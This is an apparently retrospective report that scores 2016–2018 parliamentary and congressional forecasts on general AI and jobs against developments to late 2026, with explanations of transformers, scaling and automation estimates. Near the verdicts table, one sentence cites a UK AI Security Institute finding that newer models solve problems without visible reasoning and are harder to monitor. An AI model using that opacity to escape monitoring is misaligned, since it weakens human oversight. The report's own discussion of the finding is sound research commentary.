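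MIRI argued that work on making general AI safe could begin before anyone knew how such a machine would work, because theory has often come first. Mathematicians developed probability theory long before anyone built modern machine learning, and researchers now use it to prove things about how learning systems behave. MIRI also had two research plans, in case it was wrong about the design. One was meant to apply whatever general AI looked like, and the other assumed that it would resemble the machine learning of the time.

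There was a case for preparing early even if general AI was probably far off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the safety research takes 15 years and that general AI has a one in ten chance of arriving within that time. A government that waits for clear signs will probably be fine. But if general AI does arrive within those 15 years, the government will have the machines before it has the means to control them, and more money can't make up for the lost time.

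Bostrom made a milder version of the case to the Lords. He said it might not be too early to commit to the principle that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, rather than one company or country. He added that this had no bearing on current systems and that he wasn't suggesting a law for next year. He also made a point closer to the other side's view, warning that people who see a robot do one task often wrongly assume it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do.

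The Cambridge centres gave the Lords a broader agenda. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, summarised a submission written with colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, and elsewhere. The first part was about who would benefit from AI and who would not, the second about the possibility that future advances might pose a catastrophic risk, and the third about how governments might reduce the risks or make them worse. The summary has no date for general AI. The order of the parts does not fit the distraction argument well, since a centre founded to study threats to human survival put the distribution of benefits first.

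Stephen Cave was the main author of a separate submission from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, staff from each centre helped with the other's submission. The existential-risk centre had also joined Bostrom's institute and two other groups in sending evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016. Several submissions in favour of preparing therefore came from a small circle of people who knew one another.

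### OpenAI's argument from computing power

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, put forward the most technical argument that general AI might come early. He was cautious in 2016, telling the Senate in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades". But he also said that the field was moving from narrow systems to general ones, by which he meant systems with several abilities that could improvise when they ran into trouble. He wanted the government to measure progress so that people could tell it from hype, and he thought public contests could help. In DARPA's 2004 race for driverless cars, the best entrant covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and three years later six of eleven teams finished a course that imitated a city.

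In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, from June 2018, Brockman explained that AI depends on algorithms, data and "compute", the amount of calculation a computer does. OpenAI had measured the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012. A training run is the whole process of adjusting a network on its examples. The compute used in these runs had doubled every three and a half months, for a total increase of 300,000-fold.

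For something that doubles every *d* months, the growth after *t* months is

2^(*t*/*d*)

A 300,000-fold increase is a little over 18 doublings, which take about 64 months, or just over five years, at three and a half months each. Brockman therefore rounded up when he said "six years", since six full years at this rate would have given an increase of about 1.6 million-fold. He gave Moore's law, the usual yardstick for progress in computer hardware, a doubling time of 18 months. Over the same 64 months, that gives only a 12-fold increase, which is the figure he quoted.

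He expected the trend to continue for at least five more years, which would multiply compute by roughly another 145,000. He asked the representatives to imagine a phone battery that lasts a day. If its life grew by as much as compute already had, it would last 800 years, and after the further increase it would last 100 million years.

None of this shows that general AI was near, because compute is an input to a network and doesn't measure what the network can do. Brockman's case also depended on the same kind of network continuing to gain abilities as it grew. His evidence was that it had done so until then. The basic idea dated from the 1980s, when computers could only run networks too small to be interesting. In 2012 a larger network beat every other method at classifying images. The same technique then replaced older methods in speech recognition and translation, and progressed from simple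 Atari games to Go. OpenAI's newest program had reached semi-professional level at Dota, a team strategy game, after playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Yet by Brockman's rough comparison, networks still had only about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones.

The Dota program played only Dota, just as AlphaGo played only Go, but Brockman's claim was about the method. A network that learned to recognise images could have learned speech if its trainers had given it recordings instead. Both men were accurate in 2018, because Wooldridge was describing what a finished program could do and Brockman was describing how many different programs one technique could produce.

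The data argument probably challenged Wooldridge more directly, since he had tied success to tasks with plentiful labelled examples. Brockman said that newer systems relied less on these. Some generated their own data by playing games or practising in a simulation. Others learned from ordinary unlabelled text, including a recent OpenAI language model trained on 7,000 books.

Brockman partly acknowledged a weakness in the trend. Some of the growth came from faster chips, but some came from using many computers at once, which costs more money. The Dota program alone needed about 10,000 machines. He answered that more than 45 start-ups were designing new computers for AI, mostly with proven technology. His employer, OpenAI, also had an interest in the question, because it existed to make sure that general AI went well, and its work would have seemed less urgent if general AI was a century away.

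Bill Foster, a member of Congress and former physicist, had reached a similar view on his own. He told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that in the 1990s he had used neural networks to classify particle collisions. He had recently tried a modern version and found that the algorithms were not so different, but the increase in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas.

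Daniel Lipinski, another member, asked why Brockman and the accountability office disagreed. Brockman said that too much of the debate rested on emotion and intuition. General AI might not come soon, he said, but given the growth in compute, "we can't rule it out". He added that as long as that growth continued, no one could see clearly what was ahead. Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly skeptical that general AI would come quickly.

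### What dates they gave

| Contributor | View on timing | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge | Not in sight and no known path, but not impossible | None |
| Walsh and Naughton | Superintelligence is a remote threat | None in the Lords' account |
| Persons | Unlikely to be fully achieved for decades, if ever | "Decades", with no year or percentage |
| Li | AI has a long way to go | None at the hearing |
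| MIRI | Experts disagree widely | None |
| Beard and colleagues | Future advances could pose catastrophic risk | None in the summary |
| Bostrom | Progress on reasoning and language over ten years is an open question | None |
| Brockman, 2016 | The field is moving from narrow to general systems | None in the written statement; The Register reported a spoken answer of 10 to 100 years |
| Brockman, 2018 | Five more years of growth in compute might or might not be enough | None for general AI |

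Persons took the biggest risk. "Decades" means at least two, so he was predicting that general AI would probably not be fully achieved before about 2038. Brockman took much less risk on general AI, because almost no outcome could contradict the claim that it can't be ruled out. But he also made a prediction with both a date and a number, that compute would keep growing at a similar rate until at least mid-2023.

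The contributors also sometimes meant different things by general AI. By 2018 Brockman defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", such as starting companies and writing books. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so general AI in Brockman's sense could arrive while general AI in Wooldridge's sense was still far off.

### Where they really disagreed

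The two views differ less than they first appear to. Neither side claimed that general AI existed or was certain to come soon. Bostrom and Wooldridge gave the Lords similar accounts of what AI couldn't yet do. MIRI opposed broad regulation of AI, and Wooldridge opposed a general AI law.

The witnesses disagreed about whether larger versions of the existing methods would become general. Brockman thought they might. Wooldridge saw no path to general AI, and the little progress he saw towards it was in "better ideas about the brain". Li also looked to brain science. The disagreement mattered for policy, because a government that expected scale to work would have worried about who could afford the computers. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence instead recommended that Britain look beyond deep learning and invest in less researched kinds of AI.

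Researchers could test this by training one network with far more data and compute, without preparing it for any particular task, and seeing whether it could do things nobody had trained it to do. That work had hardly begun in June 2018, so Wooldridge was extrapolating from what the programs of the past decade could do, and Brockman from how quickly their successors were growing.

Those who gave evidence also disagreed about what to do when nobody knew how far away general AI was. MIRI thought the uncertainty was itself the reason to start work. Brockman told Congress that it didn't have "the luxury of waiting" to see how general AI affected society, though his main request was a modest one, for better measurement of how fast the field was moving. Persons wanted people to be "clear-eyed" about actual risks and not to assume the technology could do far more than it could. Walsh and Naughton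 thought the worrying was already doing harm.

Whether larger networks would become general is a separate question from whether to prepare for general AI or wait. MIRI wanted to prepare, though it didn't claim that larger networks would become general, and half of its research plan was for systems that might look nothing like them. Someone could also expect larger networks to become general and still prefer to wait, expecting safety research to go faster once there was a real system to study.

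Experience with earlier technology didn't settle the question either. At a House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence hearing in November 2017, Ridley recalled "blood-curdling" presentations from 10 or 15 years before about how viruses would soon make computing impossible. He wondered whether there was a lesson in the fact that this hadn't happened. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, thought there was, and gave government bodies some of the credit for getting companies to improve their security. When Ridley asked whether the government or Apple had saved him, Briers said he suspected it was a bit of both.

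## What language models showed about both views

Larger networks trained on text did become general, at least in the sense that one program could do many tasks nobody had trained it to do. This largely settled the disagreement between Wooldridge and Brockman about methods, though people still argue about what counts as general AI. Hardly any witnesses seem to have expected the answer to come from software that predicts the next word.

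### What the evidence said about language

Getting machines to use language was one of the field's first goals. It appears in the 1955 proposal for the first AI workshop, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence quoted at the start of its report. By 2017, though, witnesses who mentioned language mostly meant speech, or software that searches and sorts what people have written.

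Three witnesses to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence described existing uses of language software, but none of them forecast a machine that could write a decent essay. Marko Balabanovic of the Digital Catapult, a British technology centre, said better speech recognition had created a new market for home assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. These assistants were already in more than 11 per cent of American homes with broadband. Timothy Lanfear of NVIDIA described a company whose software searched the medical literature for clues to new drugs. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London had just heard about chatbots that frustrated fraudsters by keeping them talking.

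The committee's own glossary had the same limits. It said that deep learning "is often used to classify information from images, text or sound". Classifying text, such as deciding whether an email is spam, is very different from writing it. The report did mention software that helped to prepare contracts and a NatWest chatbot called Cora that answered customers' basic questions.

Mercedes Bunz, a media researcher at the University of Westminster, came closer. In her *Submission to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), she wrote that AI now created information as well as managing it, and that programs trained on large amounts of data "take over knowledge tasks". She was describing the present more than forecasting, but she was right about the direction AI was taking.

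The best forecast came from Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath. In *Tomorrow comes today*, she wrote that it was "quite likely" that within 5 to 20 years AI would "capture and express all of extant culturally-communicated human knowledge". That is a fairly good description of what a language model is for. The five-year mark was September 2022, and ChatGPT was released that November.

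Bryson didn't name a method but reasoned from history. She saw continuous progress from the mechanical governors of the industrial revolution to programs that learn, and she expected the pace to increase. She also wrote that AI would not take over the world on its own, so she doesn't fit neatly into either view of general AI. The "all" in her prediction is too strong, since much human knowledge is never written down and models still get facts wrong. This report rates the prediction, which runs to 2037, as "partly borne out".

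Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017) were more cautious in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, written for the digital rights group. They had been tracking scores on published machine-learning tests and found rapid advances on a very wide range of problems. From this they concluded that there was "some possibility" of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years. That phrase is too vague to score, but the conclusion was at least based on data.

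Eckersley and colleagues also discussed an agent that could read and handle some of a person's email. They argued that machine learning needed enormous numbers of examples and that nobody can easily share large collections of private email, so only the big email providers could do this research directly. The argument was sensible at the time, but OpenAI, which ran no email service, built models that could draft and answer email after training mostly on other kinds of text. Eckersley and colleagues, like Wooldridge, had assumed that each task needed its own supply of examples.

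The American evidence contained less about language. None of the first sixteen entries in the volume from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy contains a forecast that machines would write, translate or hold a conversation. The closest is a proposal for virtual-reality classrooms with programmed teachers. Daniel Bryant, a software engineer, complained that programs extracted text from PDF files so badly that the world needed a new format. Programs later became much better at reading PDFs, and the format is still in use.

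*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced a network design called the transformer about twelve weeks before the Lords' deadline. Nearly all well-known language models since then have used it. Bryson, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the UKCRC all answered the question about the pace of progress without mentioning the transformer. It's hard to blame them, because the paper was mainly about translation and nobody could have predicted ChatGPT from its results.

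The Lords debated their committee's report in November 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Rees (2018) listed translation among the skills machines could now gain without detailed programming, and said AI was "still at the baby stage".

### How a language model works

With a transformer, predicting the next piece of text goes roughly like this:

1. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a list of numbers. Training adjusts these lists, and tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar numbers.
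2. The network then updates each token's list using the tokens before it, a step called *attention*. Take "The suitcase wouldn't close because it". For the word "it", the network might give a weight of 0.7 to "suitcase", 0.2 to "close" and 0.1 to everything else, and blend their information in those proportions. The list for "it" now carries information about a suitcase.
3. The network repeats this through many layers, with further calculations in between.
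4. At the end it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Was" might get 0.6 and "banana" almost nothing.
5. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. If the network gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*). A probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and a probability of 0.8 costs only 0.22. As with any neural network, training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.
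6. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Older language networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This made it practical to use the huge amounts of computing power that Brockman had described to Congress.

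Step 5 also removes the need for anyone to label the examples, because the next word on the page is the answer. A book of 100,000 words therefore provides about 100,000 examples with answers. Wooldridge was right that programs needed huge numbers of examples, but the web already held them for thousands of tasks, though nobody had put them there for that purpose.

### Why one network could do many tasks

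Predicting the next word sometimes requires doing a task. A network needs some French to continue "The French for cheese is" and arithmetic to continue a page of sums. To continue a comment that describes a computer program, it has to write the program. A network that gets better at predicting text across the whole web therefore has to learn some of each skill, and it uses the same weights for all of them. This was the transfer between tasks that seemed to be missing in 2017.

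OpenAI's first model of this type, trained on 7,000 books, still needed extra training for each task. Radford and colleagues trained its successor, GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, on about 8 million web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). GPT-2 was a cleaner test because they tried it on tasks without further training. When they put "TL;DR:" after an article, the model produced a rough summary.

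They also had it translate from French to English. It scored 11.5 on the usual scale, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. This was a poor result, but the team had not meant the model to translate and had deliberately removed non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text.

The next step was mostly an increase in size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable numbers. A user could type a few examples of a new task and the model would often continue the pattern, with no change to those numbers. It got essentially every two-digit addition right, while a version with 13 billion adjustable numbers got about half. As Brockman had bet, the same kind of network gained abilities as it grew.

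The systems of 2026 owe a lot to scale, but also to further training and connections to other software. A model that only continues text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), trained GPT-3 further on answers that people had written and ranked. People preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later developers also trained models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and connected them to search engines and other software.

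### From GPT-2 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, October 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion.

The number of users shows that people find the models useful, but it says little about how hard the work is. A better measure is how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave models a set of mostly software tasks and estimated the length at which each model succeeded half the time. For GPT-2 it was about two seconds. For the best model of early 2025 it was about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months. Twenty-one more months at that rate gives

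50 × 2^(21/7) = 400 minutes

which is a little under seven hours. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress at least kept up with the trend.

In mathematics the change was more sudden:

- In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.
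- By July a counterexample found with an AI model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026) explained it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.
- In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents did it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
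- In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) described the proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.
- In November mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the subject.

Several great problems, including P versus NP, are still open. But nobody in the 2017 hearings described anything like this happening within ten years.

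### How Parliament described the change

The Lords committee's 2018 glossary had no entry for language models, but by 2023 a different Lords committee was holding an inquiry solely into them.

At a UK Parliament hearing that September, a witness said that earlier researchers had tried to handle language through logic and grammar, but "in practice, this proved impossible". The witness said researchers succeeded by using data, often from people, to reconstruct human thinking. The witness described the data behind large language models as "the whole of the internet" and everything ever written, which exaggerates but gives a fair idea of the scale.

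The same witness rejected the idea of a universal intelligence and regarded human intelligence as just one form. That view implies that the question of when machines will reach "general" intelligence is badly framed. This may be the most sensible evidence Parliament heard about definitions, and it came after language models had made the earlier definitions awkward to use.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) dealt with practical matters such as liability, the testing of high-risk models and whether regulators had enough staff, and it gave copyright its own chapter. In April the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), agreed with the committee that language models would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet. In November Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, opened a debate on the report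 (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

The comparison with the internet is a claim about how much society will change, so a minister could accept it and still think general AI was a long way off. But the comparison differs greatly from the Lords' 2018 conclusion that many hopes and fears about AI were out of proportion.

### Verdicts on the two views

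| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | As a guide to the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge: real progress comes on closely defined tasks with plentiful examples | Not borne out as a forecast | Poor |
| Wooldridge: reasoning about decisions in language may be AI's defining challenge | Partly borne out | Good |
| Wooldridge and Li: brain science would help lead the way | Not borne out | Poor |
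| Persons: general AI unlikely to be fully achieved for decades | Not yet due | Poor |
| Walsh and Naughton: superintelligence is remote | Too vague to score | Poor |
| MIRI: AI will eventually surpass people in general reasoning | Too vague to score | Good |
| Bostrom: progress on language and reasoning is an open question | Too vague to score | Fair |
| Brockman: compute will grow at a similar rate until 2023 | Partly borne out | Good |
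| Brockman: larger networks may keep gaining abilities | Borne out | Very good |
| Brockman: general AI soon can't be ruled out | Too vague to score | Good |

Wooldridge did better on language than his reputation as a sceptic might suggest, and the challenge he named is still only half solved. Models now write out steps of reasoning in ordinary sentences, which has helped them with hard problems, but a written explanation doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

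Li's call for closer work with neuroscience may still have been good advice, but it anticipated later progress less well. Although neural networks borrowed their basic idea from the brain long ago, most of the gains after 2017 came from more text, more computing power and better training.

Persons's forecast runs until about 2038. Whether it holds depends on the word "fully" and on how general AI is defined. The systems of 2026 easily meet Hurd and Kelly's test of doing more than one task and moving between them by reasoning. They can probably do most of the intellectual work that a person does at a computer. They don't match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, as the White House's advisers required, and Brockman's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work is harder still. A reader in 2018 would nonetheless have taken "for decades if at all" to mean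 that nothing much like these systems was coming soon.

Brockman's forecast implied that compute would grow roughly 145,000-fold over five years. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, found growth equivalent to between 1,000-fold and 3,100-fold over five years, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 50 to 140. The growth was still enormous by the standards of almost any other industry, and he was right about its effects.

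Bostrom called progress an open question, which was a safe claim, but he also named reasoning, common sense and language as the abilities to watch. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the most exciting uses of a general-purpose technology may not be obvious at first, and that people discover them by playing with it. The public found many of ChatGPT's uses this way.

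MIRI's case for preparing didn't depend on a date, so the early arrival of capable systems strengthens it. One of its two research plans assumed that general AI would resemble the machine learning of 2016, which proved to be the closer guess. But MIRI didn't foresee that a machine would learn so much from ordinary writing. A minister who accepted its argument would have known to start early, but not which developments to look for.

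Given past AI winters, the Lords thought the excitement about AI was unlikely to last indefinitely, and investors did lose some of their enthusiasm in late 2026. Chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). In the same two months, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A fall in share prices is therefore very weak evidence about whether the technology has stopped improving.

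### Can the narrow view be defended?

Someone who held the narrow view in 2017 could still make a reasonable case for it. Current systems fail at unexpected tasks, none has passed an agreed test of general AI, and Wooldridge described the programs of his day correctly.

Language models do fail, and their abilities are uneven. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. It would be unusual for a person who could prove new theorems to bluff this often. Results within mathematics are uneven too. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) recounts that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. The company withdrew three of its manuscripts the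 next day.

These results show that language models are uneven, but they are not narrow in the way AlphaGo was. AlphaGo could only play Go, while a single language model can translate a letter, fix a program and work on a theorem, with varying success. Failing at nine-tenths of a list of research problems also means failing at much harder tasks than anyone had in mind in 2017. The guessing may not be a fixed limit of the method, because models differ so much. The same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave a rate of only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

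Bostrom warned the Lords about judging a machine's abilities from a single task, and his warning applies to both sides. An AI that proves a theorem may not be able to run an office, and one that gets a simple fact wrong may still be able to prove the theorem.

The point about tests is weaker than it sounds, because there is no agreed test of general AI and so no result could have counted against the narrow view on this score. The best-known candidate is the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran it with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Few people took this as proof of general AI, and perhaps they were right, since people use their minds for much more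 than fooling a stranger for five minutes. But a view can't be much use as a forecast if its holders reject each test once a machine passes it.

Wooldridge's description of AI in 2017 holds up well. The programs then in use were narrow, and nobody knew how to build general AI. It was useful to tell politicians this, because it corrected the picture of AI given by films.

The Lords, however, had asked for forecasts, and an accurate account of existing programs was a poor basis for them because it left out how quickly the programs' methods were changing. The transformer, for example, had been public for four months when the committee began its hearings.

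## Predictions about jobs

A contributor could think general AI was a century away and still worry about jobs, because a program that can only read invoices may replace a clerk who spends the day reading them. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called AI's effect on the economy one of the most contentious issues of its inquiry. Most of the estimates it had seen put between 10 and 50 per cent of jobs in countries like Britain at risk over the following 10 to 20 years.

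Some contributors expected AI to eliminate a large share of jobs in that time. Others expected it to change what people do at work without reducing the number of jobs by much. A few thought nobody could know. By December 2026, those who expected little net loss had been the most accurate about the total number of jobs, but many contributors had misjudged whose work would change first.

### What contributors expected

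Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, and Angus Knowles-Cutler, a vice chairman of the consultancy Deloitte, appeared before MPs together in June 2016. With the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, they had estimated that technology could automate about 35 per cent of British jobs within 10 to 20 years. Both men sounded more hopeful in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) than the figure's frequent use as a prediction of mass unemployment would suggest.

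Knowles-Cutler said that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in the previous 15 years and had directly or indirectly created 3.5 million, which paid £10,000 a year more on average. He had also asked a young colleague to repeat a day's work he did in 1985, which had taken 12 hours and involved six librarians, microfiches and a hand calculator. She finished in 40 minutes, 18 times as fast, yet his industry had grown since 1985.

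Osborne agreed that new occupations would appear, but he worried that they would pay poorly. Social skills are the hardest for machines to copy, but plenty of people have them, so employers don't pay much for them. A driver who lost a job to a machine might find service work but earn a lot less.

The gloomier forecasts given to the Lords came mainly from think tanks and charities, along with some academics. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence named the Charities Aid Foundation and Warwick Business School among those who thought AI might automate many blue- and white-collar jobs so quickly that people would struggle to find others. A company, Contact Centre Systems, made the most precise forecast. It expected call centres, which employed just under a million people, to need 40 per cent fewer staff by 2020 and 70 per cent fewer by 2025.

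Several Americans were just as worried. In the responses the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published, Chris Nicholson of Skymind wrote that technological change would "throw people out of work" and that the government's response would probably be insufficient. He expected unemployment, drug use and suicides to rise in the hardest-hit sectors, and suggested looking at a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The "Concerned Truck Driver" warned of higher unemployment than in the 2008 crisis. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2016), a digital rights group, was optimistic about AI in general but expected it to spread fast and have significant effects on jobs.

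Travis McCrory, a student, told the White House office to assume that an AI would affect a market much as one extremely skilled person would. The comparison works well for a single program, but a company can run thousands of copies at once.

Businesses mostly expected AI to change tasks. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in its evidence to the Lords, distinguished between "enabling" technologies, which make a worker more productive, and "replacing" technologies, which do the work instead. A laptop enables a manager, while an automatic switchboard replaces an operator. Dave Coplin of Microsoft told MPs that talk of humans versus machines was the wrong way to start the discussion. Mike Wilson of ABB, which makes industrial robots, said that British factories had 31 robots for every 10,000 workers, compared with about 160 in Germany, and that more robots would lead to more jobs.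 Both companies sold the technology in question and could be expected to say this, but the history that Knowles-Cutler described supported their view.

The consultancies' views differed. PwC's economists thought that up to 30 per cent of British jobs were at high risk by the 2030s, but that growth would create enough new ones to keep total employment about the same. Deloitte told the Commons of a possible "hollowing out" of middle-income jobs, but noted that British employment had more than doubled in a century and a half of technological change. Accenture's submission to the Lords focused more on who would need help, and listed groups that earlier changes had left behind, including women, minorities and disabled people.

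Neither British committee's list of written evidence includes a trade union. This is a strange gap, given how much time both inquiries spent on work, and it isn't clear whether the unions saw AI as a distant problem or had other priorities. The TUC, whose member unions represent 5.3 million workers, did give evidence to a later Commons inquiry into AI and the workforce. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* that AI was reshaping tasks, pay and conditions in virtually every sector. Frey gave evidence to the same inquiry in July 2026 (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

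Richard Susskind, who advised the Lord Chief Justice on technology, distrusted all of these numbers. He told the Lords that there was "no evidence from the future", that many predictions of job losses were "entirely unreliable", and that predicting new jobs was even harder. He also criticised the "quasi-science" of the big consulting firms. Olly Buston of the think tank Future Advocacy agreed that many predictions were "evidence light", although his own organisation had published a report that autumn on which parts of Britain automation would affect most.

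### How Frey and Osborne made their estimate

Much of the argument about jobs went back to one paper, *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

1. They took 702 occupations from an official American database that describes what each one involves.
2. Machine-learning researchers met at Oxford and labelled 70 of these occupations by hand. They gave a 1 if they thought computers could do the whole job, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt confident about.
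3. Frey and Osborne chose nine measures of things that computers found difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. A statistical model learned how the labels related to these nine measures, and then gave all 702 occupations a probability between 0 and 1. Occupations with similar measures got similar probabilities.
4. They called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was above 0.7, and added up everyone who worked in one.

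The headline figure is therefore

share at high risk = (jobs in occupations with *p* > 0.7) ÷ (all jobs)

An occupation at 0.71 adds all its workers to the total, and one at 0.69 adds none.

Cashiers had a probability *p* of 0.97, which is roughly the chance that the researchers at Oxford would have labelled the job 1 (automatable). It doesn't mean that 97 per cent of cashiers will lose their jobs, or that there is a 97 per cent chance of shops replacing them. Frey and Osborne checked the model by hiding some of the labels, and it predicted them well. The model therefore matched the researchers' judgements closely, but the researchers could still have been wrong about what computers would learn to do.

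*Agiletown* (2014), the British version of Frey and Osborne's study, produced with Deloitte, put 35 per cent of British jobs at risk from automation. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also cited similar research by the Bank of England, which estimated that up to 15 million British jobs, nearly half the total, were at risk.

Knowles-Cutler told MPs that the 35 per cent figure was "purely from a technology point of view". It left out political resistance, the difficulty of installing the machines, and their cost compared with that of workers. He thought employers would put off buying technology for as long as they could hire cheap labour.

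It also left out new jobs, which is mainly why "at high risk" is not a forecast of unemployment. Knowles-Cutler said that technology had destroyed 800,000 British jobs since 2001 but created 3.5 million, a net gain of 2.7 million. Someone who had correctly predicted the losses would still have been wrong to conclude that 800,000 more people would be out of work.

### Scoring tasks instead of jobs

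Most jobs mix tasks a computer can do with tasks it can't. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. They found that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries, and 10 per cent in Britain, were at high risk of automation.

The example of retail salespeople shows why the figure fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.92 probability of automation, so their method counts all of them as high risk. But Arntz and colleagues looked at what these workers do and found that only 4 per cent neither dealt with customers face to face nor worked in a group. If we assume, as a simplification, that only those workers are easy to replace, the task method puts 4 in every 100 salespeople at high risk instead of all 100.

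Wholesale and retail made up a large part of the British total. Deloitte told the Commons that the sector had about 2.2 million jobs at high risk of automation, more than any other sector and 59 per cent of its workforce.

But estimates based on tasks differed widely. PwC's was 30 per cent for Britain, three times the OECD economists' figure. The task method can also make jobs look safer than they are. Osborne gave MPs the example of the typing pool, a room of people who typed up other people's documents. Word-processing software couldn't do everything the typists did, such as making coffee or chatting with colleagues, but it did enough of their work to get rid of the job. Susskind made a related objection, that companies often reorganise work around a new technology instead of using it to do the old tasks one by one.

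I find it hard to say which method was better in principle. The later evidence doesn't settle the question either, because both methods measured what machines could do, not what employers would choose.

### Which work would go first

The contributors were more definite about which jobs were most at risk. Knowles-Cutler told MPs that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. He said that 2 million jobs were at risk in retail, 1.5 million in transport and about 1 million in hotels and catering. Osborne said that better-paid occupations were safer, and that jobs in London were safer than those in the rest of the country.

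Several contributors thought creativity would protect people's jobs. The innovation charity Nesta gave the Commons the best explanation. It wrote that computers do well when someone can specify a problem clearly and measure success, but struggle when nobody can fully describe the finished product in advance. Novels and advertisements fit the second description quite well. Future Advocacy wanted schools to concentrate on creativity, judgement and social skills. The PHG Foundation, a health policy group, told the Lords that AI couldn't easily displace skills such as creativity, social interaction, manual dexterity and intelligence.

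Some witnesses thought office work was at risk. Osborne mentioned paralegals, junior lawyers, accountants and auditors. Rose Luckin, the education researcher, said that schools were teaching the routine mental skills that were easiest to automate, and the UKCRC made a similar claim about routine knowledge work. The historian David Edgerton reminded the Lords that in 1963 Harold Wilson had expected computers to hit the white-collar professions particularly hard.

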